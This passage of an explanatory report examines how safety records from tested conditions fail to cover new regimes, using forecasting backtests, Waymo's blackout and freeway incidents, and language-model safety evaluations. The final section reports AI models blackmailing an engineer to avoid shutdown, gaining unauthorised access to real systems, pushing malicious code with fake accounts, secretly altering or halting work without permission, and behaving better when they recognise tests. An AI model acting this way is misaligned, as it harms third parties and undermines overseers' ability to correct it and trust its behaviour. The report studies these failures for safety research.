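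Unlike the systems in tournaments, these models received mostly unlabelled numbers and could not search. Naming the country and starting date helped for COVID-19, turning the correlation positive, though it may also have let the models recall what happened. The same information made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median was about seven million times too high.

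A forecaster also has to update its forecasts at the right time. *RAP* (2026) tested this with agents that forecast shifts in research attention at five dates. The researchers shuffled each agent's five answers among the dates, which should lower accuracy if the agent's updates are at all well timed. Accuracy stayed almost the same or rose, in one case from 34.7% to 37.3%, so although the agents changed their forecasts, the timing did not match changes in the world.

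Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving, within the year, a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and that AI then solved one. One miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but he describes errors in the same direction every year.

### What a dated forecast proves

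A published forecast with a reliable date proves that the forecaster committed to a probability before the outcome was known. No backtest can prove this, however carefully the tester filters the data. A record of published forecasts must include every version that a team entered, or data snooping can distort it just as it can distort a backtest.

The Cassi entry that Dominus analysed dates from 10 May 2026, so its forecasts that had been settled by August were made at most three months ahead. The date doesn't show which regimes the record covers. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a forecast that last year's version made during a crisis is only indirect evidence about this year's version.

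Any split of the record has to use something known in advance, such as the topic, date or market price, because splitting by whether each event happened would run into the forecaster's dilemma again. An operator can also score a fixed status-quo forecast on the same questions, quarter by quarter. If that forecast did very well in every quarter, like the 5% forecaster with a score of 0.0475, the record probably contains no break in conditions, however many questions it holds.

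## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout and in freeway work zones

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in more than a dozen American cities and publishes how often they crash. The record is long and, on ordinary streets, very good, but it comes mostly from familiar conditions. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the cars had trouble in two less familiar ones, a citywide power failure and closed freeway lanes.

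### The crash record on surface streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety data. They drove 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

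| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance can't explain the gap between three serious crashes and 58, because the 95% interval around a count of three reaches only to about nine. The true count may be somewhat higher, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and some reports don't arrive in time.

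Waymo calculates its human baseline fairly carefully. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the same counties, then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Fraud analysts use the same importance weighting on groups of payments. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adds an estimate of those that human drivers never report. It doesn't do this for serious and airbag crashes, so human drivers probably look a little safer than they are. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

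An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points the same way. It covered about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

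Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear collisions the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%.

The comparison leaves out freeways. In notes to an earlier edition of the data, Waymo said it had driven too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers and would report them separately once it had enough. Snow is missing too, because none of the five areas gets much of it.

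### The conditions a system is meant for

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A developer can define the domain by area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's domain has always had such limits. For example, analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

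The design domain is the set of conditions the cars are meant to handle, while regime coverage depends on the conditions they have encountered. A condition can be in the domain for years before it occurs on a large scale, and until then the driving record contains almost no evidence of how the cars handle it.

A robotaxi operator, unlike a weather service, can shrink the domain in which its model operates. If Waymo takes its cars off freeways, the future share of freeway miles in the mixture identity becomes zero, and a high error rate on freeways no longer affects passengers. This works well for conditions the operator can foresee, but less well for a sudden event that affects hundreds of cars already on the road.

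### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Occasionally, a car first sends a request for an employee to confirm that its choice is safe, and waits for the reply.

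Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and wrote that they had worked in smaller outages.

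A dark traffic light was therefore a familiar input, and the new element was the number of them. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 30 employees each answer two requests a minute, or 60 in total. In a small outage the cars send 20 requests a minute and hardly wait at all. In a large one they send 90, so the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and a car that asks now will wait five minutes for its answer. Yet each car behaves exactly as it did in the small outage. (In reality the growth would slow down, because a waiting car sends no new requests.)

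This fault was in the fleet and its support staff together, because each car's delay depended on how many other cars were sending requests. Testing one car at one dark junction, however often, would not have revealed it.

Human drivers also struggled during the blackout. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home. Much of the congestion would have occurred without any robotaxis. But human drivers don't need a reply from an office before they cross a junction, so the backlog of requests was a weakness of Waymo's own system. The company treated it as one and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Only another large outage, or a realistic simulation of one, can test this fix.

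The episode hardly appears in the crash record. Waymo's comparison includes the risk from a stopped car only if a crash follows, so it omits a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes without being hit.

### Closed lanes on freeways

The freeway problems developed over seven months. The Washington Times (2026) reports the dates of the spring incidents from Waymo's recall filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn incidents.

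| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes ramp-closure signs in the Phoenix area and enters a work zone |
| 19 April | The same happens five more times in the Phoenix area |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo suspends all freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
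| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more, on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, since Waymo owns the cars. The June recall covered 3,871 of them, according to a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Waymo gave two possible causes in its filing. The software could fail to recognize the work zone, or it could err by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car might detect the closure and still drive into it because the software ranked another danger as worse.

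The recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) describes new software meant to detect work zones and keep the cars out of them. The autumn incidents show that the repair was incomplete. Judging whether it helped requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, considered Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones despite the company's corrective measures. It also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a car tried to pass police who were slowing all lanes of traffic. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's freeway ban applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for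 service and for testing. The ban will last until Waymo has corrected the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 work site involved no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also paused freeway driving everywhere else to evaluate its performance. Before that, it had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

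A few days later Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy by the end of November, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already corrected with a software update.

Waymo and the DMV agree on most of the facts but weigh them differently. Waymo counts collisions, and there were none in the autumn incidents, while the DMV counts entries into places where a collision could kill a road worker. The DMV's measure is more useful for telling robustness from narrow coverage, because a driving error reveals a weakness even when nobody is in the way.

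The 13 spring incidents also clustered on just three dates. Since every car runs much the same software, a closure that one car mishandles can trip up the next. Seven cars ending up between the same kind of cones on one day is therefore probably closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

### Counting exposure by condition

The published figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate for either episode. For the blackout, Waymo reported how many signals its cars crossed successfully but not how many they got stuck at. For the freeways, the filings list the failures but not the closures that the cars handled correctly. Eleven incidents would be a failure rate of 1.1% if the cars met 1,000 closures in the autumn, but 0.011% if they met 100,000.

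In exposure accounting, the operator counts how often the system encountered each condition and how often it failed there. The unit of exposure has to suit the hazard. Miles are a reasonable unit for ordinary crashes, but a thousand freeway miles without work zones give the system no chance to enter a closed lane.

| Condition | Suitable unit | Published figure | What a rate would also require |
|---|---|---|---|
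| Surface streets | Mile | 271.3 million miles, with crashes | Nothing for the average; mileage by hour and weather for a finer split |
| Dark traffic lights | Outage, by size | Over 7,000 signals crossed in one large outage | Cars that got stuck, and the number and size of other outages |
| Freeway work zones | Closure encountered | At least 24 incidents | Closures that cars handled correctly |

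Once an operator has such counts, it can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate from a record with no failures. Suppose the fleet fails with probability p in each outage, and the outages are independent. The chance of no failure in n outages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. This chance is about 5% when np is 3, so after n outages without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

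Thirty small outages without trouble would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%, and that limit would apply only to small outages. If no earlier outage had darkened a third of the city, the record contains no large outages and provides no limit on the failure rate in large ones. Counting the 7,000 signals as separate trials would give a limit of 0.04% if every crossing had gone well, but they all belong to one outage, so the effective sample size is far smaller.

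The rule also applies to Waymo's argument about collisions. With 11 incidents and no collision, it gives an upper limit of 27% for the chance of a collision per incident. The exact calculation, which is better for so few trials, gives 24%. The autumn record would therefore be unsurprising even if entering a closed lane led to a crash one time in five.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

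Waymo's total is now within four million miles of the 275 million required, which few people expected in 2016. Mileage alone doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation also requires that no fatal crash occurred. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, since it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The calculation also treats all miles alike. A fleet could drive all 275 million in dry weather on city streets, and the result would not show how safely it drives on freeways.

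### Estimating what the log has not yet seen

The rule of three applies to conditions that someone has thought to list. Another method estimates how often conditions not on the list will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War.

An operator keeps a log of unusual events and sorts them by type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is

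number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

If a log of 1,000 events contains 40 types that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a type not in the log is 40/1,000, or 4%. An event removed at random from the log has a 4% chance of being of a type not found among the remaining 999, because 40 of the 1,000 events are the only ones of their type. The next event should be about as likely to be of a type not in the full log.

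The estimate can be too low if a fleet operator logs related events separately. Suppose the operator logs each of the 7,000 dark signals as its own event. The log then holds 8,000 events, and the estimate falls from 4% to 0.5%, although the operator has learned nothing from the blackout about other kinds of surprise. The operator should count one outage as one event, and seven cars in the same closure as one event too.

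The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type also depends on how finely the operator divides the types. Five of Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 give a small example. For the first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The second followed an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The other three concerned freeway work zones in June, closed freeway lanes in November, and police hand signals. If work zones and closed lanes are one type, three types occurred only once, and the estimated chance that the next recall will be of a new type is 3/5, or 60%. If they are two types, all five types occurred only once, and the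 estimate is 100%. Five events are too few for either figure to mean much, but they suggest that Waymo's list of difficult conditions is still incomplete.

Finally, the method assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. A log from city streets can't be used to estimate how often surprises will occur during the first winter in a snowy city. The method also measures only how often surprises occur, not how dangerous they will be.

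### Testing predictors on scenes they have not seen

Counting exposure can show that a condition is rare in the record, but testing is still needed to find out how the software performs in it. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) describes a way to build out-of-distribution tests from existing driving data.

The researchers tested trajectory prediction, which is one part of driving. The software receives the recent movements of the road users in a scene, usually with a map, and predicts where they will go next. The researchers used about 45,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. They tested published research models, not the software in Waymo's taxis.

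The method has two steps. A first function describes every scene by one property, such as how dangerous it is. A second function withholds the scenes at one extreme, about 15% of the total, and the models train only on the rest. The researchers did this for three properties:

- Irrelevant road users. Human annotators had marked which road users affect the behavior of the self-driving car. The researchers withheld the scenes with the most irrelevant ones, then deleted these from the scenes. A good model's prediction for the car should hardly change.
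- Safety. They withheld the scenes in which other road users posed the greatest difficulty for the car, for instance because their paths crossed its own.
- Road layout. They grouped the maps by structure and withheld the most distinctive groups, which were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

As a control, they split the scenes at random. Each model predicts six possible paths, and one of the main measures is the distance between the actual end point and the closest of the six predicted end points. Averaged over the models, this error was less than 1% larger on the withheld scenes of the random split. It was 21% larger in the first shifted test, 11% in the safety test and 13% for the new road layouts.

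The safety test had the smallest increase in distance of the three shifts, so it would look the mildest by that measure alone, but it had the largest increase in predicted collisions. The share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path rose by 26%.

Navarro and colleagues then combined the results into two scores. Quality compares a model with a naive one that sees only the car's own past movement. Stability compares the model with itself when it was trained and tested on the random split. For each error measure, both scores use the same formula:

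score = √(reference error / model error on familiar scenes × reference error / model error on withheld scenes)

In the test with new road layouts, for example, the Wayformer model's end-point error was 2.72 m on familiar scenes and 2.93 m on withheld ones. The naive model's errors were 8.04 m and 7.68 m, which are 2.96 and 2.62 times as large, giving Wayformer a quality score of 2.78. With the random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 m and 2.33 m, so its stability score is 0.82. The researchers average such scores over five error measures, and then over the three shifted tests.

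| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. The naive model is the most stable and by far the worst because, like the weakest yearbook classifiers, it had little accuracy to lose. AutoBot is the least stable, and its collision rate rose by 45% in the safety test, but it still had the lowest collision rate, 3.2% of scenes compared with 6.6% for Wayformer. An operator who cares about collisions might choose AutoBot despite its stability score.

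Removing the dangerous scenes makes the remaining ones easier, which can lower a model's error on familiar scenes and raise its stability score without making it more robust. Wayformer's end-point error on familiar scenes was 2.11 m in the safety test and 2.31 m with the random split. This helped raise its stability in the safety test to 1.03, as if the shift had improved the model. Navarro and colleagues also attribute all the smaller differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per test, so some of those differences may be due to chance in training.

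The method's most useful feature for robotaxis is that anyone can add another property to it. A developer could withhold every scene with traffic cones or a closed lane, train on the rest, and measure the errors on the withheld scenes before opening freeways to passengers. This would test whether the software can handle closures absent from its training data, although good predictions of other road users' paths don't guarantee good driving. The method would not have exposed the fault that affected the robotaxis during the blackout, because no single scene contains a queue of requests from several hundred cars.

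### What the crash record establishes

The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these five areas. The difference is too large for chance or the known faults of the baseline to explain. The average for all human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. But a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars also had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models.

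The fleet's expansion into new cities also provides some evidence of robustness. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which included Atlanta for the first time, reported that the company's performance remained strong. How much evidence each city adds depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had there.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
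| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 |

The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence of safety, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time. The less severe crashes are more informative. The cars had about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with about 56 expected for human drivers. They evidently coped with a new city, but Atlanta resembled the cities they already knew, with mild weather and similar streets, so the change of regime was moderate.

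The record also pools all versions of Waymo's software, which keeps changing, so good results from older versions could hide a decline in the current one's safety. Subtracting the totals up to March 2026 from those up to June gives a rough check. In those three months the cars had about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 per million before. Late reports may still raise the newer figure, but there is no sign that safety has worsened.

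The same three months include all 13 of the spring incidents in freeway work zones, so the crash rate on surface streets was lowest while the cars were repeatedly driving into closed freeway lanes. A passenger crossing Phoenix on ordinary streets can rely on the published figures, but someone deciding whether to let the cars back onto freeways needs to know how many closures they have encountered and how many they handled correctly.

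## Safety behaviour of language models beyond the situations tested

A language model can do serious harm only in a situation that offers the chance. Good conduct here means that the model doesn't deceive people, sabotage their work or exceed its permissions, even if that would help it finish a task. Most requests, such as those for help with emails, homework and code, don't test this, so a model that would behave badly under pressure can answer millions of them without misbehaving.

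Suppose an assistant has handled a million conversations without serious misconduct. If each one were an equally good test, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of misconduct at 0.0003%. But if only ten of them gave the assistant both a reason and an opportunity to do harm, the record would be compatible with misconduct in up to 26% of such situations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for serious misconduct in about 481 million transcripts, including many from the company's own tests and training. The search found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from one outside partner, under the same unusual condition. The models' instructions described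 a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

The average over 481 million transcripts doesn't show how the models behave under that condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a similar one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval, which the developer never gave. The 21% includes failed attempts, so it isn't directly comparable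 with the earlier rate of one in 120 million, and both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Even so, the gap between the two rates comes largely from what each is averaged over.

### When training resembles the test

Dangerous situations are rare in use, so developers construct them. In a honeypot test, the model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and comes across an unethical way to reach its goal. For example, it learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

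A low rate of misconduct on such a test is good evidence only if the model's training did not resemble the test. To measure how much this matters, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and tested it on three honeypots, which offered it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's original training data predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so it could not have learned about that scenario from the data.

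| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Average misconduct in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

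The last two methods look equally good on the honeypots alone, so the researchers also ran an automated audit that they had kept out of training. The honeypots repeat three plots, whereas the audit covers many kinds of misconduct in other settings. In such audits, one AI model usually plays the user and simulates the surroundings over many turns, and another grades the transcript. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on the audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained to give advice had the best overall audit score, although in its training data the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it.

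The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. Like CLIP's score on sketches, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score is weak evidence of robustness because the model was trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues add that training directly on such dilemmas is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

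### What carried over further

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures to a gap in training coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of chats without tools, so it did not cover work as an agent. They think the model fell back on its pretraining data when it worked as an agent, and those data contain many stories about badly behaved AIs. In one honeypot, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

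They therefore tried to change what the model had learned from such texts. They trained models on generated documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large mixture of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The 65% rate comes from one honeypot in a different training setup, so the reduction can't be compared directly with those in the table. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

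The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Before training on the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misconduct rate in the honeypots was 19% instead of 1%, so the topic of the conversations can't have been the main cause of the improvement.

These experiments are good evidence that some training carries over further than other training, but weaker evidence of how far it carries over. They used an older version of the audit, which covers a finite list of failures. Anthropic also uses held-out tests to choose between training methods, which gradually makes the tests less independent, even if no test case enters the training data. This is the same data-snooping problem as in the trading backtests, and only a fresh audit can show how much it has inflated the chosen method's results.

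OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result than Anthropic's. Training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, instead of badly behaved ones, made no substantial difference to its scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that the method doesn't work everywhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents can also change the effect of later training. Two models given the same later training in good conduct adopted different values when the earlier documents described different intended behaviour.

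In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues selected the best of many methods, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every model released since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which still misbehaved in AISI's exercise.

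Models that passed older honeypots have also misbehaved in new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had reason to object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the older honeypots, never altered it secretly, but in 8 of 20 runs it halted or changed the work without permission and told the team. The researchers had refined the scenario to find failures in these two models, so the rates can't be used to rank models or predict their behaviour in deployment. They do show that a score of 0% on one set of scenarios may not carry over to another.

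### From one agent to a team

Developers train and test most models as single agents, but companies increasingly run them in teams. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this change of regime by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. No agent had a harmful role or a conflicting goal.

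One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. In a second task, a news recommender had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation, and these goals also conflicted.

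The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. The score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
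| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

These differences are regime sensitivities, and they vary so much between tasks that an operator can't use the difference on one task to predict the difference on another. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender. An operator could not have predicted either gap from its behaviour as a single agent.

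Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, so teams ran the finished program on real data and noticed missed patients less often than single agents did. When an agent on a team did notice, it was more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it left nobody in charge of the result. As in the San Francisco blackout, testing one unit at a time could not have revealed the fault.

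The researchers compared runs statistically to estimate how much this explains. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This reduction probably overstates the role of responsibility, because the AI model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, although its instructions required it to quote evidence for every label. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

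The experiments with changed teams are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the changes. In the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to alter any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. A safety document that the manager wrote at the start raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, since they didn't test the program any more often. Together, the two measures added 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 they only partly closed the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't reliably help either.

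In another set of tasks, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. All the models tested came from Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether the same remedies work for other developers' models.

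### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misconduct by its models is low. It holds that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the known forms of misconduct would probably do little harm, that unnoticed misconduct that is both severe and general is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The evidence for the third claim includes experience with earlier models and audit results.

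In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right for the models of July 2026, mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training in good conduct. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

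How long a finding of low risk will hold depends on why the risk is low. The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the chance of success is 0.1%, the risk is small however the model behaves. If a more capable successor raises that chance to 10%, the risk grows a hundredfold even if the successor attempts catastrophe no more often. The weaker model's record would not reveal this increase, because all of it was collected when serious attempts would almost always have failed.

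That regime is already changing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. The limits of models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

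In August, before METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of the cybersecurity incidents. According to a news report on Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one because of the uncertainty. Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, METR had access to extensive additional data.

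### Tests as a regime of their own

Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, test conditions are a separate regime, and passed tests cover only that regime.

Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests, which by the rule of three puts its rate of misconduct below 1%. Suppose also that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognised 29% of them, 213 informative tests remain, and the limit rises only to 1.4%. If it recognised 95%, 15 remain, and the limit is about 20%. The limit therefore depends heavily on how often the model recognises tests, which is difficult to measure.

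The simplest measure of whether a model recognises a test is how often it writes that it may be in one. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and models from other companies in at most 2. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. It may miss more in newer models, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

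Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, puts the rate of recognition at about 29% by this method. When the testers suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested or watched, the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, its overall rate of misconduct was lower than that of two earlier models tested without suppression. This suggests that recognition accounted for some but not most of the model's good conduct, provided that the suppression worked and affected nothing else.

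Sonnet 4.5's good score has two possible explanations that are hard to separate. Its training included dilemmas like the honeypots, as described above. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' inner workings, says instead that the model had a 0% rate of misconduct in Anthropic's tests because it had become much better at noticing them. In either case, the score doesn't show how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation that it believed was real.

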